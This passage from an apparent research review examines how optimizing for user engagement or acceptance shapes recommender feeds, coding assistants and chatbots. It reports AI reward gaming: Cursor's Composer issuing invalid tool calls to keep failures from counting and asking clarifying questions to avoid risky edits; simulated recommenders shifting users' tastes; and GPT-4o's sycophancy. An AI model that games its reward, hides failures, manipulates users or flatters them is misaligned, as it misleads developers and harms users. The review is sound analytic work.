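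The paper's title refers to a decrease in utility, but the results are more modest. Users' choices became more similar without a corresponding gain in value, and the users who fell furthest short of the ideal value tended to be those whose choices had converged most. Users with unusual tastes are likely to do worst because a simple model represents them badly. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues reweighted the training data to correct for the recommender's influence, which both raised value and reduced similarity. Much of the problem may therefore come from treating influenced choices as if they were free.

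These results depend on simulated people whose tastes never change and who consume something in every round, however poor the recommendations. Researchers are only now setting up direct tests of such loops on live feeds. The AEA RCT Registry, where economists register experiments in advance, lists one planned for June 2026 to March 2027. It would run parallel versions of the Graze Trending News feed to see how the ranking design affects the way attention builds up around established publishers.

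### Accepting what is close enough

People can also become more alike in what they produce. *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023) models people who use generative AI for a task they could do themselves, such as writing an abstract. In the model, all possible outputs are equally good, and people differ only in taste. The AI is given the distribution of tastes in the population. If a user tells it nothing about their own taste, it produces the average by default.

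A user can describe their taste more precisely, but this takes effort. If s is the imperfect description the user gives and μ is the average taste, the AI produces

output = w·s + (1 − w)·μ

where w, between 0 and 1, is higher the more precise the description is. The user chooses how much effort to make by weighing its cost against the squared distance between the output and what they wanted. They can also do the task alone for a fixed cost.

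People therefore fall into three groups. Those with common tastes accept the AI's default, those with less common tastes put in some effort to steer the AI, and those with the rarest tastes work without the AI. With the values Castro and colleagues use to illustrate the model, roughly 61% of users accept the default. These are the users within about 0.87 standard deviations of the average.

Work changes most for people who are moderately far from the average. Someone 0.8 standard deviations from the average accepts the default, so their output moves by the full 0.8. Someone 2 standard deviations away makes the effort to steer the AI, and their output ends up only about 0.4 closer to the average than they wanted.

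If developers train the next model on these outputs, it learns a narrower range of tastes and becomes harder to steer toward unusual ones. Castro and colleagues call the result a homogenization "death spiral". People who give up on the AI and work alone slow this spiral, because their work puts variety back into the training data. Making the AI easier to steer and training it on the work of people with distinctive tastes also help.

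In this model, an accepted output is usually closer to what a typical person would have produced than the user's own work would have been, so accepting it moves people toward prevailing practice. This happens even if the AI isn't trained on acceptance, and the users are behaving sensibly, since the effort they save outweighs the mismatch. Outputs become less varied without becoming worse. In support, Castro and colleagues cite an experiment by Doshi and Hauser (2024) in which AI help made short stories more creative but also more similar to one another.

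### Why a click can misstate what a person wants

Both of these models assume that people choose what they want, as far as they can judge it. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) drops that assumption. It compares a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing a guest finish it. The guest may love the chips, or may be hoping somebody will take the bowl away.

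Their model gives each user two sets of preferences, one impulsive and one considered. After each item, the considered side still wants more with probability q. Separately, each item has a probability p of triggering the impulse to see one more, in which case the user continues whether or not the considered side has had enough. Let v be the average value of an item while the considered side is still interested, and W the value of whatever else the user could be doing in that time. If the user visits at all, the averages are

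session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the time when the user wants to be on the feed. The second covers the time when only impulse keeps them scrolling, and they lose W on each item. W corresponds to the default action here, so net value is the value the feed adds.

The table uses invented values of v = 2 and W = 1:

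| Content | q | p | Average session length | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Somewhat harder to stop | 0.80 | 0.50 | 6 | 4 |
| Much harder to stop | 0.80 | 0.80 | 9 | 1 |
| Harder still | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0 (user quits) | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.89 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

An A/B test on session length would rate the changes in the third row and the last row equally. In both, sessions grow from five items to nine, but users lose most of the value in one and nearly double it in the other. If the platform keeps making its content harder to stop, engagement rises until a visit is no longer worth the time, and then the user abruptly leaves. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p changes, the setting with the most engagement leaves the user with a net value of zero.

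This happens even though the platform in the model aims only to make its users happy, because it mistakenly treats what people do as what they want. Impulsive appeal is not always bad, however. If content that is harder to stop consuming is also more valuable, engagement and value can rise together up to a point.

The model is theoretical and doesn't estimate p for any real platform. It also assumes that a person's considered preferences are their real ones. Not everyone will accept this, since people can be as wrong about what they ought to enjoy as about what they click on. But the model shows that a feed can conform closely to a person's behavior while moving away from what they would choose on reflection.

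### Twitter's ranking and what users said they wanted

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. The participants then saw all the tweets in random order. For each one, they reported how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

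| Outcome | Ranked tweets compared with most recent tweets (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility toward the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

Twitter had found in its own A/B tests that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked timeline. Yet users wanted the ranked tweets only slightly more than the latest ones, and wanted the ranked political tweets less. The two-preferences model would predict this for content that appeals to impulse, although the study didn't test whether impulse was the cause.

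The researchers then built a third timeline from the same 20 or so tweets by choosing the ten each person had said they most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. But almost all the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. The new timeline had less hostility toward the reader's own side, but about as much toward the other side.

The engagement ranking exposed people to more political disagreement than they said they wanted, and following their stated wishes would have made their feeds more like-minded. This counts against the idea that optimizing for clicks simply tells people what they already believe. Ranking by survey answers, one possible replacement for ranking by clicks, can also promote conformity. However, the timeline based on stated wishes drew on a small pool of tweets, about half of them selected by Twitter's ranking.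 With a larger pool, people might have chosen more civil tweets from the other side.

The study has other limits. It covered only one period, its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and they rated every tweet instead of scrolling past the ones that didn't interest them.

### Changing the user instead of the advice

A feed could also raise acceptance by changing its users so that they accept more. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, point out that a recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve either by learning more about its users or by making them, or its audience as a whole, easier to predict.

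In one experiment, researchers built a simple simulation of a news site in which seeing an article on a topic increases a user's interest in that topic, and users who dislike what they see come back less often. In the basic version, the recommender learns only to predict the current click. In another version, 20 such recommenders trained in parallel, and every ten steps a separate program replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. The recommenders selected this way predicted clicks more accurately, but their users' interests also changed faster and further, and the audience narrowed more quickly to a single type of user.

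The outer program works roughly like a company that keeps whichever version wins an A/B test. None of the recommenders was optimizing for future clicks, but selection favored those whose side effects made later predictions easier. Developers who train only on immediate responses to avoid this problem may therefore bring it back when they choose between finished versions. Krueger and colleagues stress that they built the drift in interests into the simulation, and that they found selection can speed it up.

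In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train recommenders on simulated users whose tastes gradually shift toward those the feed can easily satisfy. They scored each recommender twice, first against users' tastes at the time of each suggestion and then against the tastes those users started with.

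| What the recommender maximized | Score by current tastes | Score by original tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Long-term engagement, with a penalty for changing tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The recommender that planned ahead got the most engagement, but its users gained nothing from its recommendations, judged by their original tastes. The penalty reduced engagement somewhat and kept the recommendations close to what users had wanted at the start. It is only a partial solution, because people often change their tastes for good reasons, and a feed that prevented such changes would be conformist in another way.

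Carroll and colleagues also built the danger in deliberately, by making users with certain tastes more predictable, which rewarded the recommender for pushing people toward those tastes. They noted that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted influence of this kind occurs on real platforms.

There is good evidence that a real feed can change people, but not that it does so to make them easier to please. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid 4,965 American users of X (formerly Twitter) to use either its algorithmic feed or its chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved political opinions to the right. Of those who switched, 25.2% called the criminal investigations into Donald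 Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed. Those who switched were also more likely to follow conservative accounts (11.7% against 8.0%).

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because people kept following the accounts they had found through it. Another possibility is that the people who had chosen the chronological feed, about a quarter of the sample, differ from other users in ways the survey didn't capture.

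The simulations explain why a feed might gain from changing its users, and the experiment shows that X's feed did change them. Neither shows that the feed changed users because doing so raised engagement. X's algorithm may have shifted opinions as a side effect of promoting whatever got the most responses, without the shift itself increasing engagement.

### What audits and field experiments show

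Audits of feeds have often found that users' own choices explain much of what they see. For instance, Milli and colleagues cite studies in which viewers often reached extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and links from other sites. These studies came after many people suspected YouTube of leading viewers to extreme videos step by step. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones and detected no effect on political attitudes.

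The experiment on X weakens both findings. An earlier recommendation may have prompted a subscription that looks like the user's own choice. If so, audits that treat the list of followed accounts as given will underestimate the algorithm's influence, and so will experiments that only switch the algorithm off.

Gauthier and colleagues also found that posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. News organizations accounted for 26.7% of posts in the chronological feed but 11.3% in the algorithmic one, while the share from entertainment accounts was higher in the algorithmic feed (51.6%, compared with 42.4%), as was the share from political activists (27.3%, compared with 21.5%). The like counts suggest that the algorithm strongly favors posts that are already popular, although some may have become popular because the algorithm promoted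 them.

The feed conformed less clearly to each user's politics. Conservative posts made up 9.3% of the political posts Democrats saw with the algorithm and 5.4% without it. Yet the algorithm boosted activists from a user's own side more than activists from the other side, for supporters of both parties.

*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) studies the same question using a model of whom people retweet. It estimates that a chronological feed would reduce engagement by an average of 1.5 retweets per user. The feed would also spread people's attention more evenly over the accounts they already retweet, instead of concentrating it on those that similar users favor. This matches the direction of the feedback-loop simulation, but it is a model estimate and doesn't show that the concentration grows over time.

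Other researchers have changed the ranking itself. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* describes an experiment with 1,256 American users of X in the summer of 2024. Participants felt less negative toward the other party when the researchers filtered out posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, and more hostile when the researchers amplified such posts. The shift was about as large as the country usually sees in three years.

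The largest test so far suggests that platforms could move away from divisive content without necessarily reducing the time users spend on them. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to test different rankings of Facebook, Reddit and X posts with 9,386 people for up to six months around the 2024 US election. Some participants kept the platforms' own rankings, and the rest got one of five alternatives. One promoted compassionate or thoughtful posts, and another replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats.

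Taken together, the alternative feeds slightly reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties, by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-point scale of warmth. Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X. So less familiar material can sometimes keep people reading too, not just the posts that platforms promote. But participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, and Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being or knowledge of the news. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw the ordinary feeds on their phones.

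The evidence that feeds conform to what people do is much stronger than the evidence that they conform to what people believe. Feeds favor what a user, similar users and the crowd already respond to, including posts the user says they don't want and posts that make them angry. This is closer to conforming to prevailing taste than to telling each person what they already think. In the experiment on X, the more engaging feed changed how much people used the platform, whom they followed and what they thought about politics, so it differs from harmless-looking advice that repeats the default action and changes nothing.

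## What has happened in coding assistants?

Companies that make coding assistants have explained unusually clearly what they optimized and what went wrong. Their main products are completion tools and coding agents. A completion tool shows a suggestion as gray text while the programmer types, and the programmer accepts it with a keypress or keeps typing. A coding agent takes a request in words, then edits files and runs commands on its own. Optimizing for users' responses has pushed these products toward shorter suggestions, fewer suggestions and, in one case, an agent that avoided editing code. There is little evidence that it pushed them toward programmers' existing habits. Assistants do favor popular languages and libraries, but their training data alone can explain much of that.

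### Copilot's change of target

GitHub writes that it optimized the original Copilot for the highest acceptance rate possible. This was reasonable at the time because acceptance tracked how productive users felt. The company later realized that focusing heavily on the rate could favor many short, simple suggestions, and users told it that this didn't meet their needs. GitHub describes this as a risk and gives no figures for how short the suggestions had become or how much harm they did.

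GitHub then began to optimize for other measures, mainly accepted-and-retained characters, which counts the text that users accept and then keep. This measure and acceptance rate can favor different suggestions. Suppose a tool can either finish the current word, which takes 8 characters, or write a block of 200. Users accept the word 60% of the time and always keep it. They accept the block 25% of the time and keep 70% of its text. The word has the higher acceptance rate, but it yields an average of 4.8 retained characters per suggestion, while the block yields 35.

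Counting characters rewards length whether or not the extra text is useful. An early version of a later Copilot model, trained with reinforcement learning, produced overly long completions with too many comments (notes in the code that the computer ignores). GitHub doesn't say which part of the reward caused this. The developers penalized unnecessary comments, and users accepted and kept 20% more characters from the finished model than from its predecessor, with a 12% higher acceptance rate.

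By November 2026, Copilot's developers were tracking a dozen measures in each A/B test. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) explains that they approve a new version only if it achieves its intended improvement without a significant decline in the others. Some of their tests kept the model the same and changed only how quickly or in what way the editor displayed its suggestions:

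| Change to the editor | Accepted suggestions per user | Dismissed suggestions per user | Retained characters per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions take 11% longer to appear | −7.9% | No clear change | No clear change |
| The editor waits for the whole suggestion before showing any of it | −10.2% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Ignored suggestions don't reappear in another form | No clear change | −22.4% | No clear change |

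In the first two tests, much of the drop came from users seeing fewer suggestions. Even so, the number of accepted suggestions changed by as much as a tenth, while the amount of code users kept barely changed. A company that tracked only acceptances or dismissals could easily conclude that its suggestions had improved when only their display had.

Users' responses still influence what Copilot's model learns, though less directly than before. During training, a language model passes or fails each suggestion on explicit criteria such as correctness and necessity, and the reward depends on this grade. The developers had an AI agent revise the grader's instructions over 24 rounds so that its grades better matched users' decisions to accept or dismiss suggestions.

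### Why acceptance favors short suggestions

A longer suggestion gives the programmer more to disagree with. If each line of a seven-line function independently has a 90% chance of being what the programmer wants, the whole function has only a 48% chance. A tool that maximizes acceptance would therefore show just the first line, even though showing the whole function would supply 3.3 usable lines on average, compared with 0.9 for the single line.

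Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, tested whether a model trained on real acceptances would make this choice. They collected two weeks of records on 168,807 Copilot suggestions from 535 Microsoft programmers writing Python. They trained a model to predict acceptance from the text of the suggestion and the code around it. The model ranked an accepted suggestion above a rejected one about 70% of the time.

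Next, they took 164 small programming problems, each with a written description and a correct solution, typically seven lines long. They split each solution into tokens, the short pieces of text that language models work with. The candidates for each problem were the first token of the solution, the first two tokens, and so on up to the complete solution. None of the candidates contained an error, but only the last solved the problem. The researchers then checked which candidate the model rated most likely to be accepted.

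When the model was given only the written description, its top choices were spread almost evenly over all lengths. It showed no bias toward short suggestions, but it also didn't favor complete solutions, which would have been ideal.

The result changed when the model also saw the first one, two or three lines of the solution. For over 60 of the 164 problems, its top choice fell in the first fifth of the solution, compared with about 33 if the choices had been spread evenly. For at least 40 problems, the top choice was a single token. A completion tool that used this model to choose among candidates would often have offered a fragment even though a correct function was available.

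Mozannar and colleagues call this "some evidence" of a bias and point out two weaknesses. Their model learned only from suggestions that Copilot had shown, which may have been short to begin with. It also used embeddings, which are numerical summaries of text, and these may have biases that a fully fine-tuned language model would not. A third weakness is that no programmer saw any of these candidates. If Copilot seldom offered single tokens, the model's high scores for them were extrapolated from very few examples. The result would then be an example of extremal Goodhart, in which optimization leads to outputs unlike those on which the proxy was reliable.

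### Showing fewer suggestions

Most of Mozannar and colleagues' paper is about when a completion tool should stay silent. They reason that a suggestion is worth showing only if it saves time on average. Let V be the time needed to check the suggestion, L the time spent waiting for it, W the time needed to write the code after rejecting it, and E the time needed to edit it after accepting it. Showing the suggestion saves time only when the chance of acceptance is above

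P* = (V + L) / (W − E)

The threshold depends on how much work the suggestion would save. A short suggestion might take 3 seconds to check, with no waiting, and replace 20 seconds of writing with 5 seconds of editing. It is worth showing if the chance of acceptance is above 3/15, or 20%. A long suggestion might take 10 seconds to check and replace 120 seconds of writing with 20 seconds of editing, which lowers the threshold to 10%. A tool that applies the same threshold to both will therefore hide some long suggestions that would have saved time.

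In practice, the researchers couldn't estimate these times. Their best model explained only 13% of the variation in how long programmers took to check a suggestion. They therefore built a filter that uses only the predicted chance of acceptance, and tested it on past data. At one setting, it would have hidden 52.9% of suggestions, and programmers had rejected 91.3% of those.

Programmers had accepted 225 of every 1,000 suggestions. The filter would have hidden 529 of the 1,000, including 46 that programmers had accepted. That would have left 179 acceptances among 471 suggestions. The acceptance rate would have risen from 22.5% to about 38%, even though programmers would have lost a fifth of the suggestions they used. (The paper's formula gives 45.6%, which its authors expect is too high.) At a more cautious setting, the filter would have hidden a quarter of all suggestions but only about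 6% of the accepted ones.

Whether either trade is worthwhile depends on how distracting the rejected suggestions were and how useful the lost ones would have been. The records show neither of these, nor why programmers rejected a suggestion. In a smaller set of data from 21 programmers, a model could predict acceptance with 62% accuracy from the logs and 84% accuracy when it was also given what the programmer was doing at the time, such as thinking or reading documentation. Many rejections evidently depend more on what the programmer is doing than on the suggested code. GitHub built a minimal version of the filter into Copilot after seeing earlier versions of the work. Mozannar and colleagues cite Goodhart's law and say that only a study with users could show whether such filters make programmers more productive.

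Cursor built the decision to stay silent into its Tab model instead of adding a filter. The simplified reward that Jackson and colleagues describe, with 0.75 for an accepted suggestion and −0.25 for a rejected one, sets the threshold at a 25% chance of acceptance. More generally, if acceptance earns A and rejection costs B, a suggestion is worth showing when its chance of acceptance, p, meets the condition

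p > B / (A + B)

Raising the penalty for a rejection from 0.25 to 0.75 would raise the threshold to 50%, so the developers can adjust how cautious the model is by changing the ratio of penalty to reward.

Like a plain acceptance rate, this simple reward favors easy suggestions. A closing bracket with a 95% chance of acceptance earns 0.70 on average, while a ten-line function with a 40% chance earns 0.15. Cursor's real reward accounts for a suggestion's size, which could correct the bias, but the company hasn't published the formula.

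The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so users accepted about as many suggestions as before for the same amount of programming. If they used to accept 30 suggestions out of 100, for example, they now accept about 30 out of 79. Nearly all of the improvement came from having fewer suggestions to reject. This benefits users, because unwanted suggestions interrupt them. But the figures don't show whether the accepted suggestions became more useful, or whether the model replaced some ambitious suggestions with safer ones.

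Copilot's developers also train their model to withhold suggestions. In 45% of the examples in its first stage of training, the correct response is to suggest nothing. The developers found that models did better with real users when the training data gave more leeway to suggest nothing in ambiguous cases.

### Training an agent on users' responses

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on how to reward coding agents, describes current uses of user feedback as largely passive and offline. Developers extract signals from old logs and use them in the next round of training. Cursor went further in March 2026 with its agent Composer. Jackson and colleagues describe a cycle in which the company releases a version of the model, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model, tests it and releases it again. The cycle can repeat as often as every five hours.

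In an A/B test, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the agent responded about 10% faster. These gains are modest, but they were measured in real work, and the first two measures are harder to satisfy than one that counts how often users press a key to accept a suggestion.

Composer also learned ways to avoid bad scores without doing better work. The agent reads files and runs commands by issuing instructions called tool calls, which must be correctly formatted. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to issue invalid calls when it was likely to fail at a task, which kept the failure from counting against it. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

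Cursor's agent also gamed its reward by asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. In a simplified version of the reward, an edit scores 1 if the user is satisfied and −1 if not, while a question scores 0. If the agent has a 40% chance of satisfying the user, editing scores −0.2 on average, so asking is the better choice for the agent, even though two users in five would have received an edit they wanted. Cursor wants the agent to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward function, the incentive to ask never reversed. The company writes that the share of responses with edits would have fallen "precipitously" without intervention. Its developers noticed the decline and changed the reward.

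Cursor argues that such tricks are more likely when an agent learns from live use, but also less likely to go unnoticed. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users are trying to get something done and respond badly to an agent that doesn't help, so each trick alerts developers to a flaw, as a bug report would. The company adds that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it by definition produces a better model.

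That is true, but the reward may not capture what users want. The argument works best for failures that users can see. A programmer will soon get annoyed with an agent that asks questions and never edits anything. But they have little reason to object to an agent that writes code just as they would have, even if a better design was available, because they never see the better design. Developers in METR's 2025 trial misjudged even whether AI was saving them time. Cursor says it was the company's monitoring that caught the fall in edits.

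Some of this behavior also appears without any user feedback. Cursor trained Composer 2 in simulated coding sessions, with rewards for correctness, conciseness and good engineering practice. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the model at one stage began to leave long passages of its reasoning in code comments, and at another did everything through the terminal. Cursor added rewards for good behavior in response. For Composer 2.5, it also used written hints to correct the model at the point where it had gone wrong, for problems ranging from coding style to communication. Padding code with comments is therefore a general risk of reinforcement learning, so its appearance in Copilot is weak evidence that optimizing for acceptance is the cause.

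### Conformity, brevity or caution?

In most of the failures that GitHub, Mozannar and Cursor describe, the assistant was too brief or too cautious. A one-token suggestion adds little because the programmer was about to type it anyway, and in that respect it resembles the default action. But shortening a suggestion doesn't replace a better approach with the programmer's usual one. The filters, the silent Tab model and the agent that asked too many questions all withheld advice, which raises acceptance without changing the content of the advice that is still given.

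Completion tools do conform to the user in another sense, because they are designed to predict what the user will do. Copilot's model has to predict the developer's most likely next edit, and Cursor's Tab has a similar aim. *NES* (2025) describes another next-edit system, trained with a reward of 1 for reproducing the reference edit exactly and at most 0.5 for a similar edit. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, explains that researchers usually reward completion models for closeness to existing code because a fragment of a program often can't be run and tested. These rewards don't depend on whether a user accepts the suggestion.

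Suggesting what the user would have done anyway is less of a problem in coding assistants than in medicine, because a completion tool writes the code it suggests. A system that advises a doctor to make a referral they were already planning saves no work, since the doctor still has to make it. If a programmer would need 30 seconds to type a function but only 5 seconds to check and accept the same function, the suggestion saves 25 seconds even though the program is identical.

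Someone who was about to write an inefficient loop gets the same loop from the assistant sooner, but the program is no better. This matters more with agents, because users leave larger decisions to them, including how to structure a program and which existing software to build on.

A company could detect conformist drift by giving successive versions of an assistant the same tasks and measuring whether its choices move toward its users' habits as it trains on their responses. GitHub and Cursor report no such comparison. Cursor does hope to tailor Composer to organizations whose coding patterns differ from the norm. This would deliberately make the agent conform to local practice, which could help a team keep its code consistent or entrench its bad habits.

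### Popular languages and libraries

Conformity to prevailing practice is much easier to find. Programmers usually use libraries, which are packages of ready-made code. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) gave eight language models 525 Python tasks without naming a library. Across all the tasks, each model used only 32 to 39 different libraries. The models used NumPy, a library for numerical work, heavily. In up to 45% of the tasks where a model imported it, the reference solution didn't use it.

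They also compared established libraries with newer alternatives that were gaining users faster, as measured by the stars that programmers give to projects on GitHub:

| Purpose | Established library | Faster-growing alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Working with tables of data | pandas, in 58% of tasks | Polars, never |
| Building a web server | Flask, in 88% of responses | FastAPI, in 9% |
| Spreading work over many computers | Dask, in 52% of responses | Ray, in 16% |

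An older library can be a better choice than a fast-growing one if it is more reliable and better documented. The models' choices of programming language are harder to defend. The researchers asked the models for the initial code of five projects for which Python is a poor fit, such as a trading platform that has to react very quickly. Python was still the most common choice in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project (58%). No model used Rust, a language designed for speed and safety.

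When the researchers asked the same models to list the best languages for each project, only 7 of the 40 top recommendations matched the language the model used most. The models often didn't recommend Python for these projects, and sometimes left it off the list altogether, so the bias wasn't simply due to ignorance of the alternatives.

The amount of training data is a plausible explanation. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (Gu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 3,011 programming puzzles in each of nine languages. The best model solved 79.8% of them in Python but only 24.3% in Erlang and 20.8% in Racket, two languages with far less public code. Most failures in the rare languages were programs that didn't compile. Popularity doesn't explain every difference, since the same model did better in Go (76.8%) and Rust (71.2%) than in C (67.8%), which is more widely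 used than either, but the large gap is between languages with plenty of public code and those with very little.

Gu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked coding tools to build whole applications while a person only passed error messages back to the tool. They compared combinations of frameworks, the prewritten code on which programmers build applications. Popular combinations typically needed one or two rounds of correction, while niche ones often needed five to ten. So an assistant that picks a popular framework may be giving good advice, because it is more likely to produce a working program with that framework.

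This advantage could reinforce itself. If assistants work better with popular tools, more programmers will choose those tools and publish code that uses them, and later models will learn from it. The loop resembles the one in simulated recommendation systems, and it doesn't require data on acceptance either. Gu and colleagues measured models at a single point in time, so their experiments don't show that the loop is happening. They say it remains an open question how to separate the effect of AI from the advantages popular tools already had.

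Twist and colleagues doubt that raw training data fully explains the models' preference for Python. Python first had the most contributors of any language on GitHub in 2024, so they would expect an even sample of GitHub's code to produce a more balanced mix. They suspect that developers either chose extra Python for the training data or encouraged its use in later training. If later training relied on human raters, and those raters preferred code they found easy to read, their approval would be part of the cause, but nobody has tested this. The models in both studies, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, are also well behind current ones.

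### Outdated code

Assistants can also conform to outdated practice. When a software library's maintainers replace a command, they usually mark the old one as deprecated, which warns programmers to stop using it before it is removed. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) cites research by Wang and colleagues on eight Python libraries, in which models used deprecated commands at rates of 25% to 38%.

The evidence here points fairly clearly to training data. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) summarizes the same research as showing that the age of the data was the main driver. A model can't know about changes made after its training ended. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) notes that the training data also mix old and new usage, so a model may keep recommending an old command after the library has changed. *Towards Knowledge Alignment in Code LLMs* (2026) likewise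 argues that old patterns can bias a model even when a valid replacement exists. It presents a method for making a model unlearn deprecated commands in favor of their replacements. The model then used fewer deprecated commands and more correct replacements, without losing its general ability to write code. If changing what the model remembers reduces the problem, users' acceptance is probably not the main cause.

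Training on acceptance could still strengthen the bias. A programmer who learned the old command may accept it more readily than an unfamiliar new one, so the system would keep suggesting it. But developers can also counter the bias. GitHub trained its newer completion model on curated modern code, and its automatic judge gives lower scores to suggestions that use deprecated commands.

### Agents in real projects

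The bias toward a few popular libraries looks weaker when agents work inside existing projects. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 pull requests written by five coding agents. A pull request is a proposed change that a project's maintainers can accept or reject. In total, the agents imported 3,988 different external libraries, far more than the few dozen that models used on isolated tasks.

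That variety probably comes from the projects more than from the agents, because only 1.3% of the pull requests added a new library. The agents mostly conformed to the individual user's existing choices, but user acceptance isn't needed to explain this. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has built-in instructions to "Mimic code style, use existing libraries and utilities", according to Amplifying, a company that studies how coding agents choose tools. Twist and Zhang suggest another reason, which is that agents often have trouble installing new packages.

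When a project doesn't already determine which tool to use, an agent may avoid popular products altogether. In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) gave Claude Code 2,430 open-ended requests in real projects without naming any tools. Building a custom solution instead of adopting an existing product was among its choices in 12 of 20 categories and was its most common choice overall. When asked for feature flags, which let developers switch parts of a program on and off, it wrote its own system rather than recommending LaunchDarkly, a commercial feature-flag service. This is hard to describe as conformist, though it spares the user from having to approve a new supplier.

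In Twist and Zhang's data, maintainers merged 76.1% of all the agents' Python pull requests but 65.5% of those that added a new library. For C#, the figures were 57.8% and 46.7%. Rewarding an agent for merged changes could therefore teach it to avoid new libraries, including ones that would improve the project. The gap may have other causes, since changes that add libraries may also be larger or riskier in other ways, and the study didn't compare otherwise similar changes.

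## Is this the same pressure that makes chatbots sycophantic?

Sycophancy means affirming a user's stated or implied view even when it is wrong or unwise. The best-documented case is the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in ChatGPT in April 2025. OpenAI writes that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company completed the rollout on a Friday, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

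The update combined several changes that had each looked good alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably added to the problem. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It hasn't published a test that adds or removes the ratings alone, so how much they contributed is unknown. The update also changed how the model used its memory of each user, which OpenAI says can worsen sycophancy in some cases.

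Before the launch, OpenAI ran an A/B test that measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Results on the company's standard tests also looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, though they were mostly worried about its tone and style. OpenAI launched the model based on the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

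User acceptance was therefore used twice, as part of the reward in training and as a reason to select the finished model. The A/B test was a poor check on the training because both relied on whether users liked the replies. A model that has learned to win approval by agreeing will look better in a test that measures approval. The testers' unease was one of the few pieces of evidence that didn't depend on user approval.

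### How optimization amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. (RLHF is short for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They start with a chatbot that gives response y to prompt x with probability π_base(y | x), and a reward model that gives the response a score r(x, y). Training pushes the chatbot toward high scores but penalizes it for moving far from its original behavior. The ideal result is

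π_β(y | x) = π_base(y | x) · e^(βr(x, y)) / Z

where β measures how strongly training pursues the reward, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In this formula, training doesn't invent new responses. It multiplies the probability of each existing response by a factor that grows with its score.

Now take prompts in which the user holds a false belief. Let A be 1 if a response agrees with the belief and 0 if it corrects it. The main theorem is that training changes the rate of agreement by

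Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z

where the covariance is over the original chatbot's responses. It is positive when agreeing responses tend to have larger factors than corrections. Because A is either 0 or 1, the change also equals

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the share of original responses that agree, and m₁ and m₀ are the average factors for agreeing and correcting responses.

Suppose a chatbot originally agrees 40% of the time, and the reward model scores every agreeing response 1 and every correction 0. At β = 1 the factors are 2.72 and 1, so Z is 0.4 × 2.72 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.69. The agreement rate rises by 0.4 × 0.6 × 1.72 / 1.69, or about 0.24, to 64%. At β = 2 it reaches 83%.

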